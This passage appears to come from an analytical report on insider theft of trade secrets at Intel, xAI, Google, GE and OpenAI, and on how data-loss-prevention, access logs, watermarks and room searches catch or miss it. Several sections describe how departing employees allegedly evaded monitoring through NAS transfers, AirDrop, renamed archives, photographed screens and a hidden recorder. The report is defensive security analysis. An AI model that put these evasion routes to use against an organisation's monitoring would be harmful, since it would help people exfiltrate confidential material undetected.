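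Intel investigated for two months. It tried to contact Luo more than a dozen times by phone, email and letter, and called his emergency contact. On 31 October 2025 it sued him in federal court in Washington state for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. It wants at least $250,000 and an order that he temporarily hand over his personal devices so it can inspect them and remove its files. Law360's *Intel Corporation v. Luo* (2025) lists the case as number 2:25-cv-02159, before Judge Kymberly Evanson.

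In its complaint, Intel treated Luo's silence as proof that he did not intend to cooperate. In the latest reported step, Luo moved to dismiss the case (Lidgett, *Former Intel Engineer Fights Trade Secret Suit*, 30 March 2026). He told the court that he had not been properly notified of the suit and had responded promptly once he learned of it.

### How an endpoint agent recognises a drive

Device control is the part of an endpoint agent that determines which hardware a work computer may use. When someone plugs in a USB drive, the drive sends the computer its device type (such as storage, keyboard or camera), manufacturer, model and usually a serial number. The agent and the operating system both read this information, and the operating system uses it to load the right driver and then presents the drive as a disk.

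The agent can then apply one of two kinds of rule. A device rule blocks the drive or makes it read-only as soon as it appears. It works equally well for code, diagrams and model weights because it doesn't need to recognise them, and the company can exempt drives it has issued by serial number. A content rule lets the drive connect and checks each file as a program tries to write it. This interrupts less ordinary work, but it fails when the agent doesn't recognise a file as confidential.

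The public accounts don't establish which kind of rule stopped Luo. ITPro reported that Intel generally bans external devices from its computers and networks, which would fit a device rule. But two earlier Intel lawsuits suggest that the company once relied on content rules. In one, Intel accused an engineer named Doyle Rivers of trying to copy a "top secret" file a few days before he left for Micron, another chipmaker. ITPro's *Ex-Intel engineer accused of attempted theft of 3D XPoint secrets* reports that Intel's system blocked that copy. Rivers also allegedly copied compiled personnel information to a USB device, which he kept plugged in for an hour late one evening. When Intel recovered the device, a forensic investigator found that someone had wiped it.

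In the other lawsuit, filed in 2021, Intel alleged that a product marketing engineer had moved 3,900 documents onto two USB drives on his last day before joining Microsoft. He was later fined $34,000 and sentenced to two years' probation, according to Thubron's *Intel sues former engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files labeled "top secret"*. A rule against all USB storage would have stopped both copies.

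### Why network storage needs its own rule

A laptop accesses a NAS device over a network, just as it does the company's file server. A rule that applies only to removable drives therefore has no effect on it.

The rule for network storage is also harder to write. A company can block every USB drive and many of its staff will hardly notice, but engineers may save files to network folders all day. The agent needs a list of the company's servers so that it can allow copies to those and block or log all others. Someone has to keep the list up to date, because the agent blocks legitimate work if a server is missing.

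Intel has not publicly explained why the second transfer succeeded. The company may have had no rule for network storage, or a rule that logged copies without blocking them. Intel detected the transfer and could count the files, so some part of its monitoring evidently recorded it.

The laptop's location also affects which controls apply. In an office, a personal storage device would normally have to join the company network to receive files, and the company can require every device to identify itself before it connects. At home, the laptop and the storage device can share a household router. Files then pass directly between them without crossing the internet or the company's proxy, so the company can't inspect the transfer on the network and has to rely on the endpoint agent.

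A company can close part of this gap by setting its virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link between a remote laptop and the office, to block the laptop from connecting to nearby devices. This also stops employees from using their home printers. News reports do not establish whether Luo was at home or in an office when he connected the NAS device.

Some of the files came from Luo's Intel accounts, so Intel could also look for the downloads on its own servers, which can log them wherever the laptop is. People who take large amounts of data tend to move it to their own workstation first, according to *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012), a paper from CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper advises companies to look for transfers that exceed an employee's normal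 traffic.

Luo allegedly copied an average of about 4,500 files a day, roughly 35 times as many as Ding uploaded on his first day. A simple file count should have detected this within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Laid-off Intel employee allegedly steals 'Top Secret' files, then disappears* reported that Intel detected the transfers soon after Luo completed them. If he copied at a steady pace, an alert and a remote lock at the end of the first day would have stopped about three-quarters of the files from leaving.

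### What a blocked attempt is worth as a signal

ITPro reported that the blocked copy on 23 July raised no red flags. According to Intel's complaint, the later transfer led to the internal investigation. Francke reported that Intel's systems did detect the external drive. Both accounts can be true, because a tool can block and log an action without anyone reviewing it.

A blocked copy is weak evidence of theft on its own. People about to lose their jobs want their family photos, payslips and performance reviews, and some will plug in a drive without remembering the policy. An analyst can learn much more by checking what the file was, whether the employee's current work required it, who owned the drive, and what else the employee had downloaded recently. Most of this takes minutes to look up. In Luo's case, the analyst would also have learned that he had received notice 16 days earlier, had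 eight days left and could open "top secret" files.

Reviewing only the blocks that occur during an employee's notice period also keeps the number of reviews manageable. PC Gamer reported that Intel announced about 4,000 job cuts that July. Suppose all of those employees had the same notice period as Luo, and one in twenty, a figure invented for illustration, triggered a block during it. That would produce 200 cases over 19 working days, or ten to eleven a day, which one or two analysts could handle. At the same rate, reviewing blocks for all 75,000 people Intel expected to employ by the end of the year would mean about 200 cases a day.

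An employee whose transfer is blocked also learns that the company has a control on that route. Someone who made a mistake will probably stop or ask for help, but an employee determined to take the files may look for another way. The days after a block therefore deserve closer attention. A company could automate some of this by tightening the employee's rules for a week or two, so that the agent blocks copies to unfamiliar storage that it would otherwise only log.

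### What Intel could have done in five days

Intel blocked the first transfer on a Wednesday and the large transfer began the following Monday, so the company had two full working days in between. The least intrusive response would have been to review the attempt the same day and ask Luo or his manager what the file was for. An innocent employee could have answered that question easily, and it would have shown anyone else that the company was watching.

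Intel could also have restricted him to the files he needed to hand over his work. That would have protected material still on its servers, but not copies already on his laptop. Taking back the laptop would have protected both. If Intel had collected it on the evening of 23 July, it would have lost six working days from someone it had already decided to let go.

Confronting an employee is also much easier before they leave. Moore and colleagues recommend deciding on a response as part of the termination plan and raising any suspicious activity at the exit interview. Intel instead spent three months trying to reach Luo through old addresses and relatives. It could tell from its records which files had been copied, but it needed his cooperation or a court order to examine the NAS device.

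These measures cause problems if a company applies them to everyone who triggers a block. Cutting off an engineer's access can halt the handover that the notice period is for. If the blocked files turn out to be holiday photos, taking a laptop from someone who has just lost their job is humiliating and may lead to a legal dispute. Employees who expect an interrogation may also be less willing to report their own mistakes. Moore and colleagues list privacy, lost productivity and the cost of monitoring as drawbacks, and insist that companies treat insiders consistently and fairly.

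A graduated response seems the best compromise. A company could review every blocked attempt by a departing employee to copy files, restrict the employee's access if the file was sensitive or the employee had made unexplained downloads, and take back the laptop if there was no credible explanation. Applying the same steps to every departing employee would reduce the risk that managers single out people they already distrust.

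### Closer monitoring once notice is given

The case for watching departing employees rests largely on CERT's collection of insider crimes from US courts. Moore and colleagues reported in 2012 that in 48 cases of intellectual-property theft, well over half of the insiders stole at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. Moore, McIntire and colleagues estimated in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2013) that reviewing each leaver's last two months of activity would catch about 70 per cent of intellectual-property thieves.

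They recommend starting before anyone resigns, by having employees agree to monitoring and acknowledge that the company owns its intellectual property. When someone is due to leave, the personnel department tells the IT staff, who examine that person's activity over the last 30 days of employment and report anything suspicious to whoever is responsible for the data. When a person gives two weeks' notice, more than half of those 30 days have already passed, so the company has to keep at least 30 days of logs and look back through them. Layoffs are easier because the company knows the date before the employee does. Luo allegedly did all of his copying within 24 days of his notice.

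Moore and colleagues also outline an automated search that raises an alert when a departing employee has emailed more than a set amount of data outside the company on any one day in the last 30 days. That search would have missed copying to a NAS device, but the same logic works with file copies in place of emails. Their list of warning signs includes large downloads to removable media or through remote file access.

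The 70 per cent estimate is probably optimistic. CERT's cases had all gone through the courts, so they exclude people who were never caught. If companies already paid more attention to departing employees, thefts near departure would be over-represented. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising a theft in the logs. Moore and colleagues left how to distinguish theft from ordinary work for later research. In 2013 they knew of no company that had tried the practice.

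Moore and colleagues also counted a thief as caught if the last theft fell within the window, even if earlier ones did not. The 2012 report gives the example of a fictional programmer who downloads source code over six months, takes the last major component in early December and leaves at the end of the year. A 30-day review would probably find the December download but none of the earlier ones. Moore and colleagues consider that good enough because they assume that most of the harm comes after the employee leaves. That assumption is a poor one when an insider passes files to someone else while still employed.

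The review would miss an employee who copied everything a year before leaving. Ding's uploads of chip documents to his first account, for example, ended almost eight months before he resigned from Google. Reviewing a full year of activity for every departing employee would take a lot of work, but a company that has kept its logs can search further back whenever the shorter review finds something suspicious.

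## xAI: source code copied by departing engineers, 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, of copying its source code to a personal cloud account on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. The company discovered the copying seventeen days later, when staff reviewed the logs of its security software. By then Li had left, after signing a statement that he had returned everything. xAI sued him in August and OpenAI, which had offered him a job, in September. A federal judge has dismissed the case against OpenAI twice, the second time for good, without deciding whether Li took the code.

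### The upload and the review that found it

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of the copying, but its allegations are unproven. Li joined xAI in February 2024, when it had about 20 engineers, and helped develop and train its Grok models. His job gave him access to components across the company's technology. On 25 July 2025, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. That same day, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled.

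That complaint describes the files only in general terms. In the later suit, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code base. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reported that Li had connected the cloud account to ChatGPT. xAI could use its own logs to see files going into such an account, but not what Li or any connected service did with them afterwards.

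xAI alleges that Li deleted his browser history and system logs, renamed files and compressed them before uploading them. It says he admitted this in two meetings, with his lawyer present, and in a handwritten statement.

Endpoint agents normally send their records to a central server, so deleting a laptop's own logs usually leaves the company with a copy. That would explain why xAI could still find the upload, though the complaint doesn't describe how its software stores records. Renaming files defeats a rule that looks for particular names, but an agent may record the old name with the new one, as Microsoft's does for USB copies. Compressing files doesn't hide where they are sent, and an agent can log the creation of a large archive shortly before an upload.

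On 11 August xAI found the copying during what it calls a "routine review" of logs from software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. The software evidently didn't stop the transfer. xAI has not explained whether the software raised an alert on 25 July or only recorded the event.

Li resigned on 28 July and worked until 1 August. The CERT researchers recommend checking a departing employee's recent activity. If xAI had done this when Li resigned, the upload would have been only three days old, and xAI would have had four days to question him and take back the laptop. xAI says it instead relied on his signed certificate and did not investigate further. Google made a similar mistake with Ding, and had less excuse, because it had already confirmed an upload when it accepted his promise.

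xAI emailed Li a demand for the files on the day it found the copying. He allegedly changed the password of the main storage account after receiving the letter, and a week later gave xAI a list of credentials that omitted the new one. His lawyer said he did not remember it. xAI also says that examiners found other accounts he had not disclosed, some containing its material. A company in this position has an awkward choice, since a letter warns the employee, but waiting for a court order leaves the files in the account for longer.

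### AirDrop copies and work chats

xAI's suit against OpenAI added allegations about a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI alleges that Fraiture accepted an OpenAI offer and then used AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices, to copy source code from his work laptop to a personal device. The alleged copying took place on 31 July, six days after Li's. Fraiture has said he deleted the material before he joined OpenAI on 2 September, and xAI itself alleged that he deleted it while on garden leave, a notice period in which an employee stays on the payroll but does not work.

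AirDrop transfers bypass network inspection, so the company needs an agent or a setting on the laptop to detect or block them. Turning AirDrop off on company Macs would have closed this route without having to recognise code. Press coverage does not explain how xAI learned of the transfer.

The other allegations concern smaller amounts of information. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reported that two former employees admitted keeping work chats on their personal devices and later sharing information from them with an unidentified third party. Another former employee tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. That attempt was easy to stop because the document was still on a system xAI controlled.

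In its answer to xAI's suit, OpenAI (2025) accused xAI of having employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and of continuing to send information to some people after they had left. If that is accurate, xAI's monitoring didn't cover some of its confidential material even before anyone decided to take it. xAI said in an amended complaint that it limited permissions for external transfers and monitored unusual downloads, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, but these measures didn't prevent the copying it alleges.

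### What the judge decided about the copying

Judge Rita Lin, who has heard both cases, issued a temporary restraining order against Li on 2 September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that an order would follow, but argued that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files, and to list every place where he had stored them. It allowed him to object to these demands under the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. It also barred him from generative-AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that the files were gone.

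OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there. In February 2026 Belanger wrote that the suit against Li was continuing alongside an FBI investigation. Li's right to stay silent makes xAI's own logs more valuable, because they may be the only record of the copying that xAI can get without his help.

OpenAI denied any part in the copying. xAI believed that a link an OpenAI recruiter sent Li the day before the upload led to cloud storage. OpenAI replied that the link led to a portal with documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it. It also said that it had not asked Li for code, and that he had not sent it any or told it about the download.

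Lin first dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI a chance to amend its complaint. She found no alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the copying or that the former employees had used stolen secrets there. "While Li and Fraiture transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices," she wrote, nothing indicated that OpenAI had told them to, according to the Daily Journal. Judges assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true, so her statement was not a finding that the transfers had happened. She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the employees.

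On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the amended complaint with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims against OpenAI again in her court. She concluded that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that xAI's new allegations concerned job interviews, and that Lin considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring.

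The June ruling decided whether OpenAI was liable on the facts xAI had alleged. It did not decide whether Li or Fraiture copied the code, whether the code qualified as a trade secret, or whether xAI had protected it well enough. Those questions remain for the case against Li and any case xAI brings against Fraiture.

Even perfect DLP records would probably not have saved xAI's suit against OpenAI. Such records can prove that files left a laptop, but xAI also needed facts about what happened at OpenAI. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI system contains a particular piece of stolen code. She also notes that the order keeping Li out of OpenAI weakened xAI's later case, because he could not have used the code in a job he never started. Still, for a company worried about its code, such an order seems worth having even if it weakens a later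 lawsuit.

### A full copy on every laptop

Source code is hard to police because engineers have to copy it to do their jobs. Most use Git, a program that records every change to a project, and start work by "cloning" the repository, which normally downloads all of its files and their history. *Source Code Protection with DLP*, a page by Netwrix, which sells an endpoint agent, notes that this puts complete copies on tens or even hundreds of laptops, where each copy is an ordinary folder.

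A rule against copying code would therefore mostly flag ordinary work. Li's broad responsibilities made the problem worse, because having the whole code base on his laptop might not have looked odd for someone who worked on every part of it.

Many AI engineers also work on Linux machines or on remote servers that they control from a laptop. Some endpoint agents, including Microsoft's, don't support Linux. When the code is on a remote server, an agent on the laptop may detect only an encrypted connection and a window of text, though it can still record a file that the engineer downloads to the laptop. To detect and block transfers straight from the server to an outside address, the company needs logs from the server and a limit on which addresses the server can reach.

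### What repository logs add

The server that hosts a repository can record who cloned or updated it, when, and from which address. This record doesn't depend on the laptop's operating system, and an employee can't alter it by deleting the laptop's logs. It also covers the remote machines that an endpoint agent may miss, because they have to get the code from the same server.

The most useful log entries show activity that doesn't fit normal work. After the first clone, an engineer usually downloads only the changes, so a second full clone is unusual unless they have just received a new computer. A person who clones thirty repositories in an afternoon, including several their team never uses, is easier to spot than one who opens thirty design documents. But automated build systems clone repositories constantly, so the company has to separate their accounts from people's accounts.

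Repository logs record downloads, but not what happens to the files afterwards. If Li already had the code on his laptop, as his job suggests, the server may have had nothing to record on 25 July. The endpoint agent had to detect the transfer from the laptop to the personal account. The repository log would still have helped xAI work out what he could have taken, even if he had renamed and compressed the files, by showing which repositories he had downloaded and how recent his copies were.

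### How a tool recognises code

Content fingerprints can recognise a company's own code if someone has indexed it. Many products use a simpler approach and just try to recognise whether a file is code. One common method uses n-grams, short runs of n consecutive characters. The Python fragment "self.x", for example, contains four runs of three characters: "sel", "elf", "lf." and "f.x".

In the textbook version of the method, the tool's developer counts the n-grams in many samples of each programming language and ranks them from most to least common. The tool ranks the n-grams in a new file the same way and compares the two lists. If "elf" is the fourth most common n-gram in the file, the sixth in the Python samples and the 300th in the Java samples, the tool adds 2 to the file's distance from Python and 296 to its distance from Java. It repeats this for all the common n-grams and chooses the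 language with the smallest total.

Other products use trained classifiers. Cloudflare's *Detect source code leaks with Data Loss Prevention* (2025) announced checks based on natural language processing for 12 programming languages, including Python, C++ and Rust. Neither method can identify who owns the code, because a company's secret training program and a free tutorial both look like Python.

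### Why 98 per cent accuracy isn't a rate of catching theft

Netwrix advertises "98% accuracy in identifying programming languages", but its page does not describe the test files. Netwrix also acknowledges there that DLP software cannot distinguish proprietary code from open-source libraries on the same disk.

To catch a theft, the tool also has to run on the right machine, cover the channel the employee uses and be able to read the file, and somebody has to notice the alert.

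Recognising code more accurately can increase the number of false alarms. In an invented example, engineers make 200,000 transfers of source files a day, of which 20 are thefts. A tool that recognises 98 per cent of the files as code, and alerts on all of those, will raise 196,000 alerts a day. About one in 10,000 will be a theft. The tool has identified the files correctly, but it raises false alarms on 98 per cent of the harmless transfers.

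The alerts become usable when the tool also checks where files are going, and most of the improvement comes from knowing whose account receives them. If one harmless transfer in a thousand goes to a personal account, and all 20 thefts do, the tool will raise about 216 alerts a day, and roughly one in eleven will be a theft.

### Cloudflare gives up on fragments

Cloudflare, which inspects companies' web traffic, changed its code detection in July 2026 to reduce false alarms. Until then it had scanned parts of files and messages. According to Cloudflare's *Source code detection improvements*, it now checks only whole source files of at least 500 characters, or roughly a dozen lines. It no longer flags code inside chat messages, documentation or Word files. Customers can also set a confidence level, and raising it reduces false alarms but catches fewer files.

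The change makes sense for a company worried about someone uploading a repository file by file, because a large repository contains thousands of files above the limit. It is worse for a company whose main secret is a short function, because an engineer who pastes forty lines of a new training method into a message or a chatbot will not trigger the check. Content fingerprints can catch some of this pasted code if the company has indexed it.

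The check would probably also miss a repository that leaves as a single archive, like the compressed folder Li allegedly uploaded, because Cloudflare limits it to standalone source files and excludes code embedded in other file types. A separate rule on archives sent to personal storage would work better for that case.

### Encrypted files at General Electric

An older case shows how a company can detect hidden files without reading them. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric (GE), worked on seals for power-plant turbines. According to an FBI affidavit filed in federal court in Albany, New York, in 2018, GE discovered in late 2017 that his work computer held about 400 files he had encrypted with a program GE had not supplied.

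GE could learn little from the encrypted files, but they were unusual enough for it to install extra monitoring on Zheng's computer. In July 2018 Zheng hid encrypted files inside a picture of a sunset and emailed it to his personal address. A filter that checked only the attachment would have detected just a photograph, but the monitoring on his computer recorded him preparing it. The FBI arrested him within a month.

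A jury convicted Zheng in March 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024.

The same signal would produce more false alarms at an AI company, where engineers legitimately encrypt passwords, backups and customer data. It works best when the company supplies an approved encryption program and looks for files made with any other. Compressed files are even more common, so an archive on a laptop is weak evidence of theft until someone moves it to a personal account.

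By continuing to watch Zheng, GE obtained evidence of how he was taking the files, but the picture still reached his personal email. If GE had confronted him in 2017, it might have kept those files inside the company but had a much weaker case.

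## Google and OpenAI: photographed screens and a hidden recorder

Federal prosecutors allege that a married couple, both chip engineers, began photographing computer screens after Google detected file transfers by one of them in August 2023. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. Photographing a screen or recording a conversation doesn't copy any file on a company system, so DLP tools have nothing to log or block. Both cases are still open and the allegations are unproven.

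### The charges against three chip engineers

A grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor Ghandali, on 18 February 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office summarises the indictment in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The alleged secrets concern processor security and cryptography, not AI, but an insider could copy AI design documents in the same way.

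Samaneh Ghandali was a hardware engineer at Google and her sister was an intern there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). The Google secrets relate to Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones, which is a different product from the Tensor Processing Units in Ding's case. Khosravi applied to Google several times but was never hired. He worked for a chip company that prosecutors call Company 2, and both sisters later joined another firm, Company 3.

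Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to messaging-platform channels, each named after one of the three defendants, and that her sister sent more files to the same channels. They allege that the defendants then copied the Google secrets to personal devices and to work devices at Company 2 and Company 3.

### What Google caught

Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. Google told CNBC that routine monitoring had uncovered the theft, according to Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale ale*. The company also said it logs file transfers to outside platforms such as Telegram. Prosecutors have not publicly named the platform in this case.

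The prosecutors' summary doesn't date the first transfer, so it is unclear how quickly Google noticed, but hundreds of files had evidently left by then. Google still did better here than with Ding, whose first uploads by that month had been in his personal account for fifteen months. The destination may explain the difference, since a chip engineer has far less reason to send design files to an outside messaging service than to Google Drive.

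Google's tools could not track the files any further. After losing her access, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly signed a false affidavit stating that she had shared nothing confidential outside the company, four months before Ding signed his. Prosecutors say she and Khosravi then looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone provider keeps them. A court order like the one xAI obtained against Li would have been a stronger remedy because it would have let examiners search her devices.

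### Photographs of two companies' screens

Over the following months, the couple allegedly photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential information from Google and Company 2. Google could not have detected any of this, because it had already cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access and the couple were allegedly opening copies stored on their own devices.

Company 2 was in a better position, because Khosravi was still using its computer. The night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly used her phone to take about 24 photographs of his work screen. An endpoint agent or a document server could have recorded which files he opened that night, but not the photographs. Prosecutors say one of her personal devices accessed the pictures in Iran, which suggests that investigators learned this from a phone or an online account, not from Company 2's monitoring.

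Bloomberg Law reported 14 charges in all. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each trade-secret count and 20 for obstruction. The court scheduled a hearing for 20 February 2026 to determine who would represent the defendants. Coverage of the arrests did not mention any pleas or a trial date.

### A recorder behind a television

OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September 2026. It was a hobbyist computer with a microphone, about the size of a thumb, and Amazon sells the model for $24. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The television was in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

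Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, installed the hidden recorder around 28 September. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him. The company recovered no files from the encrypted memory card, so it had to identify him in other ways.

The room had no camera, but nearby cameras had filmed Alfozan close to it about half a dozen times in September, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. He was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which filmed him on 5 October entering and apparently looking behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification.

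The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports that an account associated with Alfozan's wife had asked a chatbot how to build, conceal and remotely access a recorder. Some of the prompts included the MAC address of the device OpenAI found, a number that identifies it on a local network. OpenAI says it used its own models to work out where the recorder came from. The complaint doesn't name the chatbot, but if it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could search records that most employers would not have.

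When OpenAI announced the discovery, it said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. That may be right, but it doesn't cover what people said aloud in the room. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that in November prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations. Many involved possible trade secrets, and he appeared to have uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company.

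Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings and says that OpenAI found the device during a routine check. Prosecutors allege that meetings were recorded "throughout September", but a recorder installed on 28 September cannot have captured them all. Alfozan may have used another device or installed this one more than once, but press accounts don't explain the discrepancy. If prosecutors are right about when the recordings were made, the check came weeks after the first of them.

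Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The indictment, dated 27 October, does not charge him with stealing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, but his lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to it.

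On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing on the request was set for 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

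### Why these methods leave no file event

An endpoint agent can record only what happens on the computer. Taking a screenshot happens there, so an agent could in principle have recorded each of Ding's. But when someone photographs the screen with a phone, the computer only displays the page, so the last event in the log is the opening of the document. If the phone sends the picture over a mobile network, the picture never reaches the company's proxy.

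A microphone leaves even less for a DLP tool to find, because a conversation may never exist as a file. The OpenAI recorder was plugged into a television, and televisions don't run endpoint agents. A physical search can still find a recorder, and a scan for unknown wireless devices may detect one that is using Wi-Fi.

Someone who copies a document by hand also leaves only the record of opening it. Printing is easier to trace because the computer sends the file to a printer. In 2017 the FBI investigated the leak of a printed intelligence report to a news site. According to the FBI's affidavit, records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer.

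Companies have no record of what employees remember, and everyone who leaves takes some of that knowledge with them. A good engineer can remember why a design works and a few important numbers, but probably not a long specification. Companies rely on confidentiality agreements to protect this knowledge. US courts also generally protect trade secrets that were memorised rather than copied, but the owner has to show that the former employee used the secret itself and not general skill.

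### Records of which documents people opened, and how fast

A document server can log who opened each file and when. The simplest alert compares a person's daily count with the usual one. At a hypothetical company, 5,000 engineers each open an average of 12 design documents a day, with a standard deviation (the usual day-to-day variation) of 5. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would trigger above 12 + 3 × 5 = 27 documents. If the counts follow a bell curve, about one in 740 will exceed that by chance, causing roughly seven false alarms a day. Real counts are less regular because people read a lot when they join a team or prepare for a review, so the company should expect more false alarms.

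This alert can catch someone who goes through a whole folder in an afternoon, and it can do so the same day. It would usually miss an employee who opens three extra documents a day to photograph them, because 15 is well below 27. A running total works better. After n working days, the extra documents number 3n, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to 5√n, assuming that one day's count doesn't affect the next. The excess reaches three standard deviations when

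**3n = 3 × 5√n, so n = 25.**

The company would therefore notice after about five working weeks, by which time the employee would have opened 75 extra documents. A new project can raise someone's total just as much, so an analyst has to ask what the person is working on. The monitoring also creates a detailed record of what every employee reads, which many of them will resent.

Counting the documents someone opens misses some photography. Khosravi's 24 photographed screens could have come from one long document, which the server would log as a single opening. A company can record each page viewed by making staff read its most sensitive documents in a browser viewer that loads one page at a time. Someone who turns a page every five seconds for ten minutes is probably not reading, though they may be looking for a diagram. Engineers would lose their offline copies, and the company still couldn't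 tell from the log whether anyone had photographed the screen.

Access records are more useful once investigators have a suspect. Before 28 September, Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Investigators also reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and queries about meetings with Saudi officials, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Many employees look up rooms and calendars, so an automatic alert on those questions would have been nearly useless. After OpenAI found the recorder, Alfozan's questions became evidence of what he may have wanted to hear.

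### Marks that tie an image to a viewer

A company can display the reader's name and the time across every page of a document, or across the whole screen. If a photograph turns up, investigators can see whose session it shows. The mark doesn't detect photography, and it doesn't help if the company never sees the picture. Before anyone takes a photograph, its main value is probably as a deterrent. The mark also clutters the page or screen, which is especially annoying on diagrams and code.

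People can also cover or crop out visible marks. In a lawsuit over hardware secrets, Apple alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who became OpenAI's hardware chief, obscured confidentiality markings on documents (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). OpenAI denies the allegations. Repeating a mark across the page makes it harder to remove without damaging the text, and an obvious attempt to remove it is evidence that the person knew the material was confidential.

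A hidden mark encodes the viewer's identity in changes too small to notice, such as differences in brightness or letter spacing. A company with 160,000 employees needs 18 bits to give each one a unique number, since 17 bits allow only 131,072. Photographs are often tilted and blurred, so the software repeats the code across the screen and takes a majority vote across the copies for each bit.

Suppose the decoder misreads each copy of a bit 20 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. With 15 copies, the majority is wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time. The chance of reading all 18 bits correctly is then about 0.996 to the power of 18, or 93 per cent. In the other 7 per cent of cases, the decoded number could belong to an innocent colleague. A company that uses hidden marks therefore needs check digits to reject bad readings, and should compare the result with its access log before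 accusing anyone.

Software that adds the mark to the whole screen covers code editors and chat windows as well as documents, but it works only on company computers. It would not have marked the Google files that the couple allegedly opened on their own devices. A mark inside the document could have survived being moved to those devices, but it would probably have identified whoever downloaded the file, not whoever took the photograph. Neither kind of mark helps with handwriting or speech.

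### Restricted rooms and narrower access

The most direct way to prevent staff from photographing a document is to ban phones from the room where they read it. They can then read it only in that room, and someone has to enforce the ban. That is reasonable for a handful of chip plans or unreleased training methods, but it would be unworkable for source code that hundreds of engineers edit every day, often from home.

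Only executives and their assistants could book the OpenAI conference room, but the camera footage suggests that Alfozan could walk in. News reports don't describe a badge reader on the door. A badge reader linked to the list of authorised people could have kept him out or alerted security within seconds, but executives would have had to let in every guest and technician.

Regular searches limit how long a hidden device can operate. If staff search a room every seven days and never miss a device, a recorder planted at a random time runs for three and a half days on average before they find it. Daily searches reduce that to half a day and may take only a few minutes per room. A permanent camera would help identify the person who planted the recorder, but it would also record confidential meetings. Pointing the camera at the door and turning off its sound avoids most of that problem.

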